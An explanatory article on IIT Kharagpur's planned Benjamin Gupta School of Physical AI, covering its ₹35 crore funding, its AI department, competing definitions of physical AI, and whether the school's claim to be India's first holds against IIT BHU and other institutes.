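# IIT Kharagpur's Benjamin Gupta School of Physical AI

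## What IIT Kharagpur announced, and who is paying

The Benjamin Gupta School of Physical AI is a planned school at the Indian Institute of Technology Kharagpur, in West Bengal. The institute announced it on 26 October 2026 and put its cost at ₹35 crore. It called the school India's first devoted to physical AI, meaning artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world. That claim is questionable because IIT BHU, in Varanasi, has a web page for its own *School of Physical AI*. As of early December 2026, the Kharagpur school is still a plan and its teaching programmes need approval, although the department at its core already exists.

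The Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs) are public engineering and science universities funded by the central government. Undergraduates enter through a national examination, JEE Advanced, which most candidates fail. Kharagpur, founded in 1951, is the oldest IIT. A crore is ten million, so ₹35 crore is 350 million rupees. The Pioneer, in *Google commits $5 million to IIT Kharagpur for AI research* (2026), converted Google's $5 million gift to around ₹46 crore, or about ₹92 to the dollar. At that rate, ₹35 crore is roughly $3.8 million.

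### The announcement

The Press Trust of India, a national news agency, carried the institute's statement, and the fullest printed version is Business Standard's *IIT-Kharagpur to set up India's first dedicated school of Physical AI* (2026). The institute, its alumnus Vinod Gupta, and the IITKGP Foundation USA, an American charity through which alumni give to Kharagpur, signed a memorandum of understanding. The school is named after Gupta's late son, Benjamin. It will house the institute's Department of Artificial Intelligence and support teaching and research across disciplines.

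The statement lists seven fields. Physics-informed machine learning trains a model to fit known physical equations as well as data. Scientific AI uses machine learning to predict, simulate or discover things in the natural sciences. A digital twin is a computer model of a particular object, such as a bridge, that engineers update with measurements from the object and use to make decisions about it. The other four fields are intelligent robotics, advanced sensing, AI-enabled experimentation and autonomous systems. Autonomous systems are machines that choose their own actions over a period without a person directing each one.

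Much of the work in these fields now relies on neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function, built from layers of simple arithmetic, that turns an input such as a camera image into an output such as a label or a steering angle. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. A loss function measures, as a single number, how far the outputs are from what the designers want. Training changes the weights in many small steps to reduce this number.

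IIT Kharagpur wants the school to develop "reliable, explainable and responsible" AI, particularly for safety-critical uses, where a failure can injure or kill people or do serious damage. The director, Suman Chakraborty, said the school would try to move beyond treating AI as a black box, a model whose outputs people can see but cannot readily explain. He wants professionals to combine algorithms with scientific knowledge of their own field. The school is meant for students, researchers and working professionals from engineering, the physical sciences, the life sciences and medicine. The institute also hopes to bring in companies, hospitals, research laboratories, startups and foreign partners, partly to retrain people already in work, but it did not name any partners.

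Teaching should begin "in the upcoming session, subject to necessary approvals". In India, a session is normally an academic year, so this probably means mid-2027, but the institute gave no date. It also did not name a head for the school, a building or any new degree, or say how many teaching posts the school will have.

### The money and the memorandum

The Vinod Gupta family will give ₹12.5 crore (about $1.4 million) and an anonymous alumnus ₹10 crore (about $1.1 million). The institute will pay the remaining ₹12.5 crore, which is a little over a third of the total and the same amount as the family whose name the school carries. IITs get their money from government grants, fees, research contracts and donations. The statement does not specify which of these will cover the institute's share, or over how many years any of the three will pay.

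A memorandum of understanding records what its signatories intend to do. Indian courts decide whether one is binding mainly by whether its wording, rather than its title, shows that the parties meant to bind themselves, and many memoranda include a clause saying they did not. A bare promise of a gift is even harder to enforce, because the Indian Contract Act of 1872 makes most agreements void if one side gives nothing in return. But such a promise can become enforceable if others act on it. In *Kedar Nath v. Gorie Mahomed* (1886), the Calcutta High Court made a man pay the 100 rupees he had promised towards a town hall in Howrah, because the organisers had hired a builder relying on such promises. By the same reasoning, a donor to the school might become liable once the institute had signed contracts in reliance on the gift. Naming the school after a donor's son might also count as giving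 something in return. How firm the pledges are depends on the wording of the memorandum, which the statement did not quote.

IIT Kharagpur gave more detail about funding earlier in the year, when it announced another school named after a donor, the Jyoti Chatterjee School of Digital Engineering, Applied Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning. Rediff's *IIT Kharagpur to Open School of Digital Learning, AI and Machine Learning* (2026) reports that Chatterjee, who graduated in 1977, committed $1 million on signing, with annual payments to follow to cover funding gaps, up to $5 million over five years. The October statement does not make clear whether the ₹35 crore is also a maximum or a fixed sum.

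Vinod Gupta studied at Kharagpur in the 1960s, then moved to the United States and built a company in Omaha, Nebraska, that compiled and sold business databases. His best-known gift to the institute is its business school, the Vinod Gupta School of Management, which opened in 1993. He has also supported its Rajiv Gandhi School of Intellectual Property Law, which opened in 2006. Business Standard's *IIT-Kgp inks MoU with George Washington University* (2015) describes one pledge of $250,000 (then ₹1.6 crore) over five years for exchanges of eight to ten students and a faculty member between the law school and its counterpart at George Washington University in Washington, DC. Gupta's earlier support had paid for exchanges, visiting lectures and scholarships for Kharagpur graduates to take a master's degree in law at George Washington.

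The family's new pledge is more than five times its 2015 pledge in dollars. Gupta's record is some reason to expect the family's money to arrive, since the business school has run for more than thirty years, but it isn't evidence about the ₹10 crore from the anonymous alumnus.

### Schools, departments and approvals

IITs use the word "school" loosely. IIT Kharagpur lists its departments, centres and schools together as "academic units" under broad faculties, so the School of Medical Science and Technology appears beside a centre for bioenergy. A department is normally the permanent home of a discipline, with its own teachers and degrees. A centre usually forms around a research theme and may later become a department. Schools vary more. The Vinod Gupta School of Management awards degrees. The Chatterjee school reports to the dean of research and development, and the institute described it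 as a departure from "traditional degree-oriented structures".

The arrangement closest to the Gupta school is at IIT Kanpur, which signed a memorandum with the Wadhwani Foundation, a philanthropic body, for a school containing a Department of Intelligent Systems and five initial research centres. However, IITs do not use the word "school" consistently. AskIITM, an information site about IIT Madras, describes that institute's Department of Data Science and Artificial Intelligence as the former Wadhwani School of Artificial Intelligence. The word therefore indicates little about the size or powers of the Kharagpur school. It is more informative that the school will contain a department that already teaches.

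Approval for a new school or degree begins inside the institute. The Institutes of Technology Act of 1961 gives each IIT a Board of Governors, which decides policy, sets up courses of study and creates academic posts. The Act also gives the Senate, made up largely of professors and chaired by the director, control over standards of teaching and examination. A proposal for a new degree ordinarily goes through the Senate, and the board decides on a new school because that involves policy and posts.

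The education ministry can also have a role in approving degrees. The Free Press Journal's *IIT-Kharagpur To Soon Launch AI Course In B-Tech* reported that the Senate had agreed to the institute's undergraduate degree in AI, but the ministry's final confirmation was still pending. Some professional degrees also need approval from an outside regulator. Bartaman Patrika's *দেশে প্রথম খড়্গপুর আইআইটিতে পড়ানো হবে মেডিকেলের এমডি* (2026) reported that Kharagpur would start an MD, a postgraduate medical degree, with recognition from the National Medical Commission. The Gupta school hopes to teach people from medicine, but a course in AI for doctors would not license anyone to practise, so it would probably not need the commission's consent.

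IIT Kharagpur did not specify which approvals are outstanding. The school could in principle open with the department's existing degrees while any new programme waits for Senate approval. Students would then initially learn the same material under the new school's name.

### The Department of Artificial Intelligence

The department began in April 2018 as a research centre. Capillary Technologies, a software company, provided the seed money, according to the centre's old website, *Centre for Artificial Intelligence*. IIT Kharagpur says the department was formally established in 2024, after bachelor's and master's degrees in AI were introduced. Virendra Tewari, then the director, inaugurated it on 29 August, according to IIT Kharagpur's *Past Events*.

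It now offers five routes of study, which IIT Kharagpur describes on the department's site:

- The BTech, or Bachelor of Technology, covers the theory, software, systems and applications of AI. The Free Press Journal gave its planned first intake as 30 students, admitted through JEE Advanced.
- The MTech, the master's degree, has four core theory courses, three core laboratory courses and a year-long research project.
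- The PhD has more than 40 students and is open to working professionals, who must spend a minimum time in residence.
- A dual degree admits undergraduates from other departments, who opt in by the end of their sixth semester.
- A "micro-specialisation" gives students elsewhere in the institute one foundation course and two electives.

The Gupta school's promise to teach working professionals and people from other disciplines thus extends something the department does on a small scale.

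Staff are the tighter limit. In mid-2026 IIT Kharagpur's *Faculty* page listed eight people: one professor, two associate professors and five assistant professors. Prabir Kumar Biswas, the professor and head, works on image and video processing. His colleagues' listed specialities include graph machine learning, big data, information retrieval, signal processing and computer vision. Three areas are close to the new school's fields. Computer vision is part of how a robot senses its surroundings. Adway Mitra works on climate informatics, a branch of scientific AI. Prabhat Kumar Mishra works on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, and he has lectured on control and on an agent's safe interaction with its environment. Nobody lists robotics, digital twins or sensing as a main speciality, although the department's project areas include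 robotics and cyber-physical systems. To cover all seven fields, the school will have to hire, or borrow people from engineering and science departments.

### Other AI work at the institute

Some of the borrowing could come from units that already work with machines. The institute runs AI4ICPS, an AI hub under the National Mission on Interdisciplinary Cyber-Physical Systems, a programme of the government's Department of Science and Technology. A cyber-physical system is machinery that software monitors and controls, such as a power grid or an automated production line, so the hub's subject overlaps heavily with physical AI. The units' work also overlaps. CRN's *IIT Kharagpur launches M.Tech in AI & CPS-PRAYAS* credits the hub with launching the master's degree in AI, while a notice from IIT Kharagpur credits the Centre of Excellence in Artificial Intelligence, the department's predecessor.

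IIT Kharagpur has also partnered with Tata Consultancy Services, the Indian software company, on a three-laboratory research centre in Kolkata for digital health, robotics and intelligent systems. In December 2025, the institute began a separate surgical robotics programme with the Intuitive Foundation. Its researchers map the decisions surgical teams make throughout an operation to find decision points and repetitive tasks where AI guidance might help, according to The Week's *IIT-Kharagpur ties up with Intuitive Foundation to develop AI-driven models* (2025). The programme is about as close to the Gupta school's stated purpose as anything on the campus, since it combines a robot, a medical setting and a risk of injury.

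The October announcement was one of several in 2026. The institute announced the Chatterjee school in March, and Rediff reported plans to test that school's AI systems in the institute's hospital, which the Gupta school might also want to do. In May the software firm Persistent Systems agreed to set up an AI laboratory in the computer science department, as the journalist Sakshi Gupta reported in *IIT Kharagpur partners with IT firm to launch AI innovation lab* (2026). By August the institute had opened a training centre in Texas, described in the Free Press Journal's *IIT Kharagpur's Houston AI Centre Aims To Build Global Platform* (2026). Google's $5 million gift followed in November, for AI training and for research in Indian languages, agriculture, materials science and education. That gift is larger than the Gupta school's announced budget. The October statement did not explain how the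 new school would divide the work with the Chatterjee school or the hub.

On 21 November, after Prime Minister Narendra Modi had visited the campus, Chakraborty told reporters that preparations were nearly complete for another AI degree, a four-year course for students who went to school in Bengali, the main language of West Bengal. According to Naya India's Hindi-language report on the degree (2026), he said lecturers would keep the essential technical concepts and explain them in familiar language, instead of using textbooks translated into difficult Bengali terminology. The degree is part of a proposed "outreach course network" for students outside the IITs' competitive admissions system.

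## What "physical AI" means

Physical AI has no agreed definition. Engineers and officials mostly use the term for robots, driverless cars and other machines that sense their surroundings and act on them. IIT Kharagpur also uses it for AI that models physical systems, such as the weather or blood flow, even if no machine moves as a result. Whether much of what the Gupta school plans to study counts as physical AI depends on which definition is used.

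### The definitions in use

The American chipmaker NVIDIA has done more than any other company to spread the term. Its page *What Is Physical AI?* defines it as technology that lets autonomous machines, such as factory robots and robotaxis, perceive, understand and carry out complex actions in the physical world. An older NVIDIA page, *What is Generative Physical AI?*, referred to models that use "motor skills". By March 2026, an earlier version of *What is Physical AI?* counted cameras among autonomous systems and included systems that "orchestrate" actions as well as those that perform them. The current definition leaves out cameras and orchestration and is closer to the ordinary idea of a robot.

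Indian officials use the term in much the same way. Ajay Kumar Sood, the Principal Scientific Adviser to the Government of India, defines physical AI as the union of AI with "machines that sense, reason, and act" in his foreword to *Physical AI*, a magazine issue by Yadav, Singh and colleagues (2026). S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's IT ministry, called it "fundamentally rooted in robotics" at a conference for entrepreneurs, according to IANS's *India must move early on physical AI, robotics to build deep-tech edge* (2026). IIT BHU gives its own school the similar purpose of developing intelligent machines, autonomous systems and robots that can perceive, reason, learn and interact with real environments.

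IIT Kharagpur's definition is similar but wider. In the statement carried by Business Standard, the institute describes systems that can "understand and interact with the physical world", using scientific principles, real-world sensing and intelligent control. The quoted phrase is almost identical to one in NVIDIA's *CES 2025 Highlights Deck*. On its own, this description suggests something like a robot, because it requires interaction and control. But the institute's list of fields also includes physics-informed machine learning, scientific AI and digital twins, which can all run on an office computer with no robot attached. If these fields are part of physical AI, rather than tools for it, a program can qualify because of what it models, whether or not it acts.

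Others use the term this way too. Two days after the Kharagpur announcement, Business Standard's *Anima Anandkumar bets on physical AI to solve science's hardest problems* (2026) described a San Francisco company, Accelerated Understanding, as a physical AI startup. Anandkumar, a professor at the California Institute of Technology and a graduate of IIT Madras, co-founded it to build models that simulate physical processes. In one project, her team designed a catheter to reduce the backflow of fluid and so prevent bacterial infection. The researchers simulated different triangular shapes inside the tube and 3D-printed a design only at the end. Anandkumar said the result cut bacterial contamination a hundredfold. The AI in this project had no body, and people made and tested the catheter.

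The most careful definition comes from the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute. In *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph published in October, the team acknowledges that the field has not settled on a meaning and proposes one. A system has physical AI if it can do four things:

- observe the state of its physical surroundings
- represent how things there relate to each other and what its actions would do
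- intervene, either directly or by sending commands to equipment
- use the results to correct what it does next.

Engineers call this cycle a closed loop. Under the Shanghai definition, a physical AI system must have one but can take any physical form. A city's traffic-control system could qualify if it measured the flow of cars, changed the signal timings and checked whether traffic improved, even though its sensors and signals would be spread over many streets. The team's main research example is a program that learned to hold hot plasma in a chosen shape by controlling the magnets of TCV, an experimental fusion reactor in Switzerland. The definition covers more than robots but excludes simulations that control nothing.

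### Where the term came from

The idea of a closed loop is much older than the term "physical AI". In the 1940s the American mathematician Norbert Wiener and others founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Its central concept was feedback, in which a system measures the effect of its last action and adjusts the next one. When AI became a separate field in the 1950s, many researchers focused on reasoning with symbols, as in chess or logic, and left motors and sensors to control engineers.

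Some roboticists later objected to this division. Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that a robot could behave intelligently by linking perception directly to action, without a central symbolic description of the world. Rolf Pfeifer and his colleagues studied how a robot's body, such as a well-designed leg or a soft gripper, could reduce what the controller has to calculate. This line of research became known as embodied AI. The term normally implies a body with sensors and motor control, as in the survey *Towards general embodied intelligence* (2026), but researchers also apply it to simulated agents that move around virtual houses. Physical AI in the Shanghai team's sense excludes these simulated agents but could include a traffic-control system, even though such a system has no single body.

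In November 2020, *Skills for physical artificial intelligence* (Miriyev and Kovac, 2020) defined "physical AI" and proposed it as a discipline. The article was the first to define the term, according to Brogan's announcement for Imperial College London, *Skills development in Physical AI could cultivate lifelike intelligent robots*. The definition, as given on the page *Physical AI (PAI)* from Empa, the Swiss materials laboratory where both men worked, covers both studying and building machines that can do things people usually expect only of intelligent living creatures. Miriyev and Kovac had lifelike robots in mind. Kovac said that robot bodies had developed far more slowly than robot "brains", and the two wanted engineers to design both together.

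Their article was mainly about teaching, which makes it a close precedent for the Gupta school. They suggested that robots' bodies had fallen behind because no university had a systematic way to teach people to build a robot's body and brain together. They proposed a combined training in materials science, mechanical engineering, computer science, biology and chemistry, and urged universities to hire staff whose priority would be research across these subjects. Computer science was only one of five subjects in their proposal, whereas the AI department will be the core of the Kharagpur school.

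Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, popularized the term. In June 2024, before a trade show in Taiwan, he called physical AI the next wave, meaning "AI that understands the laws of physics, AI that can work among us", as Quartz reported. A weather model could fit the first half of this description, though the second half suggests a robot. In a better-known speech at CES, a technology show in Las Vegas, in January 2025, he presented physical AI as the stage after AI that perceives and AI that generates text and images. "The ChatGPT moment for general robotics is just around the corner," he said, according to NVIDIA's account, referring to the November 2022 release that brought language models to a mass public. Later in 2025, he described physical AI as AI that understands the world and put general robotics in the phase after it, as NVIDIA recorded, so he has not always used the term to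 mean robots.

At CES in January 2026, Huang said that the moment was "nearly here" and that the physical world was "diverse and unpredictable". Yadav and colleagues describe this as a small retreat and as a warning to policymakers about marketing. Their warning is sensible, but the change of wording is weak evidence for it, since "nearly here" sounds at least as close as "just around the corner". In an NVIDIA press release that week, Huang also declared that the moment for robotics "is here", as Fortune (2026) pointed out. He was more cautious on stage, but his claims did not clearly weaken from one year to the next. NVIDIA also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells chips and software to companies that build robots and cars. It doesn't build the machines itself, and those companies still have to make them safe, reliable and affordable.

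### Six hard cases

The table compares the two definitions by applying the wording of each to six systems. NVIDIA and Sood share the narrow definition, and IIT Kharagpur's list of fields implies the wide one.

| System | Narrow: machines that sense, reason and act | Shanghai team: closed loop | Wide: IIT Kharagpur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Marginal | No |
| Driverless car | Yes | Yes | Yes |
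| Weather-forecasting network | No | No | Yes |
| Blood-flow model that advises a surgeon | No | No | Yes |
| Chatbot that orders parts for a factory | No | No | No |
| Factory arm that repeats one fixed motion | No | No | No |

A driverless car is a clear example of physical AI. It uses cameras and other sensors to detect the road and traffic, predicts what other drivers will do, steers and brakes in response, and checks the effect many times a second.

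A thermostat also senses and acts. It measures a room's temperature and turns the heating on below one value and off above another, in a feedback loop. It fails the narrow definition because a fixed rule is hardly reasoning, and for the same reason it lacks the "intelligent control" that IIT Kharagpur asks for. The Shanghai team's *Physical AI* treats the question as one of degree. A fixed regulator and an adaptable robot share principles of control, but the robot can cope with a far wider range of conditions. To show intelligence, the team asks for evidence of inference, prediction, planning or adaptation, beyond sensors and a switch. A thermostat that learned how quickly a house warms up, and started the heating earlier on cold mornings, would come closer to meeting all three definitions.

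A conventional factory arm has a body but doesn't meet even the narrow definition of physical AI. The first industrial robot, Unimate, began lifting hot metal castings at a General Motors plant in New Jersey in 1961. Yadav and colleagues, who contrast physical AI with such machines, describe the robots of the following sixty years as powerful but brittle, able to repeat a precise motion inside a cage but helpless when anything changed. If a part arrives five centimetres out of place, such an arm will close its gripper on empty air. If it could see the part and adjust its grip, it would meet the narrow definition, and the Shanghai team would place it near the simpler end of their scale.

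The chatbot raises a different problem because its orders have physical results, such as the delivery of a crate of bearings. The Shanghai team classifies a system by what it works on directly. The chatbot reads and writes text and stock records, so it is digital AI. A definition that also counted indirect physical results would exclude very little, since almost any software has them eventually, including a payroll system. The answer could change if the chatbot became part of a larger system that monitored the machines on the factory floor, rescheduled them and checked the results. The team accepts factory coordination as a possible example of physical AI if that whole loop exists. NVIDIA's earlier definition, which included the word "orchestrate", would also have covered such a system.

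Only the weather network and the blood-flow model fit the wide definition but not the other two. A weather network takes the present state of the atmosphere, as a grid of temperatures, pressures and winds, and calculates the state some hours later. It models a physical system but does not act on it. The Shanghai team regards a learned simulator like this as a component that could support physical AI. If a reservoir's control system used the forecasts to open its gates before a storm, then measured the water level and adjusted the gates again, the complete system would qualify. IIT Kharagpur can include the weather network on its own because its list includes scientific AI.

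The blood-flow model is the hardest of the six to exclude. Such a model might use a scan of a patient's arteries to calculate the pressure on each side of a narrowing, which would help a surgeon decide whether to operate. It could also be a digital twin if doctors kept updating it with the patient's measurements. Under the narrow definition it isn't physical AI, because the surgeon is the one who acts. But a wrong pressure could lead to an unnecessary operation, so the model, like a robot, can contribute to an injury. A school concerned with safety-critical AI therefore has good reason to study it, whether or not the school calls it physical AI.

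There are reasonable arguments for both the narrow and wide definitions. The narrower ones group together systems with the same practical difficulties. A robot has to act in time, with incomplete information, and often can't undo a mistake such as spilling a chemical or contaminating a sample as easily as a programmer can restart a simulation from a saved state. Robotics, driverless cars and automated laboratories therefore share a set of problems to research and teach. The argument for the wide definition is that the same models of heat, force and flow are useful for prediction and for control, and that a robot has to predict what its actions will do before it can choose well between them. However, if modelling a physical system is enough, physical AI includes much of the machine learning now used in physics, chemistry and engineering, and it is hard to tell from the name what a "physical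 AI" researcher does.

### The contrast with conventional AI

Physical AI uses algorithms, as all AI does, and today's leading robot models learn from large amounts of data. Neither feature distinguishes it from conventional AI, though IIT Kharagpur contrasts the two by saying that conventional AI "primarily relies on data, algorithms and digital applications". Yadav and colleagues explain that developers now train robots with the same techniques that produced chatbots, but to output movements instead of sentences. NVIDIA tells its customers to train on large datasets, both real and synthetic (generated by a simulator). Some robot models even start with the same material as a chatbot. Google DeepMind trained RT-2, which it introduced in 2023, on images and text as well as demonstrations by robots. The Shanghai team found this useful evidence that skills from digital training can carry over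 to physical tasks.

The scientific principles that IIT Kharagpur mentions also distinguish physical AI from conventional AI less reliably than they seem to. A robot model trained on demonstrations need not contain any explicit equation of motion. Physics often enters earlier, through the simulator that engineers use to produce practice data. Known equations can help a model learn from fewer examples and rule out impossible predictions, but only if they suit the situation. The Shanghai team warns that using an inaccurate friction model or treating a soft object as rigid can cause systematic errors. Conventional models trained on text and video also learn many regularities about falling, breaking and spilling, but it is uncertain whether they can apply these reliably when the objects and conditions change.

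Physical AI contrasts more clearly with digital applications, the third item on the institute's list. A chatbot can correctly explain how to pick up a glass, but a robot picking one up must estimate its weight, find a stable grip, notice when the glass starts to slip and tighten its fingers. The robot succeeds only if the glass ends up where it should. Timing also matters much more, because a correct estimate of the slip is useless if it comes too late to stop the fall.

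Physical AI also needs a different kind of data. The internet holds vast amounts of text and images, but there is no comparable record of the forces at human fingertips. Robot developers have to collect much of their data by operating machines, which can be slow, expensive and dangerous, or generate it in simulation, which is less realistic. A robot's actions also determine what data it gets. For example, it can move a camera to see behind a box, or press a surface to find out whether it is soft. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) gives physical AI two meanings, embodiment and this capacity to learn by exploring and experimenting.

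These differences apply to robots and to laboratories where AI chooses and runs the experiments. They apply much less to a weather-forecasting network, which learns from existing records and produces numbers on a computer. The institute's contrast therefore fits the narrow definition better than its own wide one. For scientific AI, only the reference to scientific principles is useful, and it applies only to models that incorporate them.

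### What the school could teach

By the Shanghai team's definition, two of the school's seven fields, intelligent robotics and autonomous systems, are directly part of physical AI. AI-enabled experimentation is too, if the AI controls the equipment and uses each result to choose the next test. Advanced sensing supplies one part of the loop. Physics-informed machine learning, scientific AI and digital twins are supporting techniques, which become part of a physical AI system when something acts on their predictions.

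IIT Kharagpur's wide definition lets the school teach all seven as subjects in their own right. This suits the people it wants to attract, since a doctor could study models of blood flow, or a civil engineer the digital twin of a bridge, without learning to program a robot. It also suits the AI department's current staff, among whom climate informatics is an established speciality and nobody lists robotics as a main one. The school could start teaching scientific AI with computers and existing datasets, whereas a serious robotics course needs machines, a workshop and people to maintain them.

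But the same freedom means a student might complete a course in "physical AI" without operating a machine. An employer who uses the term as NVIDIA and the Indian government do would probably expect some experience with robots or other equipment. The institute's list also leaves out materials and mechanical design, which Miriyev and Kovac considered essential, although other departments at Kharagpur teach both. The institute has not published a syllabus. Compulsory laboratory work with sensors and moving machines would bring the school's teaching close to the usual meaning of its name, while a syllabus of mostly modelling courses would be closer to computational science.

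## Whether the school is India's first

IIT BHU, in Varanasi, used the name "School of Physical AI" before IIT Kharagpur did. Its website had a page for the school by 19 August 2026, more than two months before Kharagpur's announcement. However, IIT BHU does not appear to have published anything about who runs the school or whom it teaches. Kharagpur's claim is narrower than the headlines suggest. According to Business Standard, the institute said it would establish "India's first dedicated academic school focused on Physical Artificial Intelligence". Whether that is true depends on the definitions of "dedicated", "academic" and "physical AI", and on whether a school exists once it is announced or only once it has students.

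### IIT BHU's School of Physical AI

IIT BHU, officially IIT (BHU) Varanasi, grew out of the engineering colleges of Banaras Hindu University, the oldest of which began teaching in 1919, and became an IIT in 2012. The page on its own School of Physical AI consists of one paragraph of aims. By 10 September, the menu on the institute's home page listed the school alongside four others, for biochemical engineering, biomedical engineering, decision science and materials science. A table further down the page lists the heads of those four schools but omits the School of Physical AI.

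The institute's recruitment pages also omit the school. IIT (BHU) Varanasi's *Rolling Advertisement for the Appointment of Faculty Positions* (2026), dated 1 July, invites applications for assistant professorships in twelve departments and one school, the NC Jain School of Decision Sciences and Engineering. IIT (BHU) Varanasi's *Advertisement for Appointment on Faculty Positions* (2026), which was online on 23 November, names six other departments and schools that have no vacancies. Together, these are the same nineteen units that have heads in the table on the home page. IIT BHU had apparently not begun to hire under the School of Physical AI's name.

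This is only weak evidence that the school has no staff. The July advertisement may be older than the school, and IIT schools can borrow teachers from departments. In the same advertisement, the mechanical engineering department seeks specialists in robotics, electrical engineering in control systems, computer science in computer vision and reinforcement learning, and ceramic engineering in autonomous laboratories. The school could draw on all of these people without having posts of its own.

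IIT BHU has given more detail about other new units. In January, IIT (BHU) Varanasi (2026) announced the NC Jain School and named its donor, Naresh C. Jain, who gave ₹5 crore. The July issue of the alumni newsletter, IIT (BHU) Varanasi's *ALMA Communiqué* (2026), gave a starting date and a named coordinator for each of two new centres, one for entrepreneurship and one for sustainability. It said a few more centres were coming but did not mention a School of Physical AI, and neither did the May or June issue. The July issue includes figures from 6 August, so the School of Physical AI was probably either very new when its page appeared or not yet ready to be announced.

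The board of an IIT ordinarily decides on a new school, but the published minutes of IIT (BHU) Varanasi's board don't settle the matter. The latest on its website appear to be IIT (BHU) Varanasi's *Minutes of the Twenty-Second (22nd) Meeting of the Board of Governors* (2026), from a meeting in April 2025, which the board confirmed only in February 2026. If later minutes take as long, a decision made in the summer of 2026 might not become public until well into 2027.

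There is therefore no public approval date for the Varanasi school, and no sign of a head, students or degrees. It may be a newly approved school that has yet to appoint anyone, or a plan that was posted on the website early. But Kharagpur's school is also still a plan, and the institute hasn't named a head for it either. Dismissing the Varanasi school because it hasn't opened would be inconsistent with calling Kharagpur's the first before it opens. If the first school is the one that admits students first, neither qualifies yet.

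### "Dedicated" and "academic"

The word "dedicated" does little to support Kharagpur's claim to be first, because IIT BHU's stated aims are entirely about physical AI, while the Kharagpur school will contain a department that teaches AI in general. When that department's master's degree began, students entered through GATE, the national examination for postgraduate engineering, with papers in data analytics, computer science, electronics or electrical engineering, according to the institute's news site, KGP Chronicle (2024). Mechanical engineering was not included, which would be an odd omission for a degree in physical AI. Unless the school changes the department's existing degrees or adds new ones, most of its students will be studying AI in general.

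Kharagpur has a much better case for the word "academic". The school will inherit the AI department's teachers and students when it opens. IIT BHU could probably assemble something similar from its existing departments, but has not said it will.

IIT Hyderabad already has a department of AI. It offers a BTech, two forms of MTech and a PhD in the subject, and it admitted its first AI undergraduates in 2019, several years before Kharagpur did. If the Kharagpur school is India's first, it can only be the first for physical AI specifically.

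### Robotics under other names

Indian universities were teaching robotics long before anyone called it physical AI. The Robert Bosch Centre for Cyber-Physical Systems, at the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru, dates from 2011, and the institute offers a master's degree in robotics and autonomous systems. That is the same subject as physical AI if the term is defined narrowly, as machines that sense, reason and act. The centre differs from a school mostly in name, since IITs attach no fixed meaning to the word "school".

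The nearest rival among the IITs, apart from Varanasi, is at Kanpur. IIT Kanpur and the Wadhwani Foundation agreed in October 2025, a year before the Kharagpur announcement, to set up the Wadhwani School of Advanced Artificial Intelligence and Intelligent Systems. Its Department of Intelligent Systems is meant to teach from the BTech to the PhD and planned to take its first students in 2026. One of the school's five initial research centres is for robotics, and another is for cybersecurity, including the security of cyber-physical systems, where an attacker can do physical damage. The other three are for advanced AI, intelligent systems development, and AI policy and outreach.

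The Kharagpur and Kanpur schools have a similar design, with a general department at the centre and robotics as one field among several. The clearest difference is that Kharagpur put "physical AI" in the name. IIT Kharagpur could reasonably say that Kanpur's school isn't dedicated to physical AI, because policy and much of cybersecurity fall outside that field, but so does much of the work of Kharagpur's own AI department, such as information retrieval.

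Several universities also started robotics degrees in 2026. In March, ETV Bharat's *IIT Madras Launches New M.Tech And MA Programs In Frontier Technologies, Governance* (2026) reported that IIT Madras was introducing an MTech in robotics. In May, IIT Guwahati launched an MTech in robotics and AI for new graduates and working professionals. BioSpectrum's report on the launch (2026) calls the degree unique and says students attend classes online and go to the campus for laboratory work and final examinations. But a state university in Delhi is starting a degree with the same name in the 2026-27 session, according to The Pioneer's *IP University launches M.Tech in Robotics, AI from 2026*. Indian universities freely claim to be first, and often a small change in wording is enough to make a new claim possible.

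Guwahati's degree also matters to Kharagpur because the Gupta school wants to teach working professionals, among other groups. Guwahati has already found a way to give them laboratory work without making them move to campus. Kharagpur hasn't said how it will do this.

The phrase "physical AI" was also in use in Indian teaching before Kharagpur's announcement. By June 2026, S-VYASA, a university in Bengaluru, was advertising a BTech in robotics and automation and defined physical AI as a field in which machines "perceive, reason, adapt, and act". This doesn't contradict Kharagpur's claim, because a single degree is not a school. The government-funded technology hubs, such as the one for autonomous navigation at IIT Hyderabad, don't contradict it either, because they mainly develop technology rather than run degrees.

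The claim doesn't hold under the wide definition of physical AI either. If the term includes scientific AI and digital twins, the departments that already use machine learning to model weather, materials or fluids were doing physical AI before the school existed. Kharagpur would then be the first to combine these subjects with robotics in one school under that name, which is more a claim about organisation than about the subject.

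### Kharagpur's other new AI school

IIT Kharagpur announced the Gupta school in 2026, after announcing another AI school, the Jyoti Chatterjee School, on 3 March that year. The Chatterjee school's donor has committed up to $5 million, roughly twice what the Gupta school's donors have pledged.

The two schools differ most in their approach to degrees. Free Press Journal's *IIT Kharagpur Announces Launch Of School Of Digital Learning, Applied AI* (2026) described the Chatterjee school as an "innovation hub" meant to speed up real-world use of AI. According to Elets Digital Learning's *IIT Kharagpur Launches School of Digital Learning, Applied AI and Machine Learning*, it follows a translational model, which means its main work is turning research into something people can use. Careers360's *IIT Kharagpur launches of school of digital learning, applied AI, machine learning* (2026) reported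 that its role would be "horizontal", so it should supply applied AI to departments across the institute instead of developing its own discipline. The Gupta school, by contrast, plans to teach and will contain a department.

This suggests a sensible division of labour. Suppose a steel company wants a digital twin of a blast furnace. Researchers in the Gupta school could work out how to model the furnace's heat and gas flow, and teach students the method. The Chatterjee school could then install the model at the plant and test whether operators make better decisions with it.

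IIT Kharagpur has not said that it will divide the work this way, and its descriptions of the schools overlap. In its October statement, the institute promises to develop technology with companies and hospitals, and Rediff reported that the Chatterjee school also plans to work with industry and healthcare. The institute also has an older AI hub, AI4ICPS. KGP Chronicle's *AI4ICPS Setting Pace for India’s Transition to Smart Industry Hub* said the institute created it to turn proofs of concept into products that industry can use at scale, specifically for cyber-physical systems. The steel company might reasonably approach any of the three.

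Some overlap is harmless, since universities often have several groups working on related topics. It becomes wasteful if each unit buys its own robots and computers, or if they compete for the same few specialists. Shared laboratories and joint appointments would reduce both problems, but the institute has not announced either.

### Other AI schools named after donors

Pushkar (2026), in *The IITs' expansion beyond engineering must continue*, argued that donors drove the IITs' earlier expansion into new subjects, and that the government's National Education Policy points to a more coherent way to diversify. He was writing about subjects beyond engineering, such as medicine, but two overlapping AI schools on one campus in less than eight months suggest that gifts can also shape how engineering is organised.

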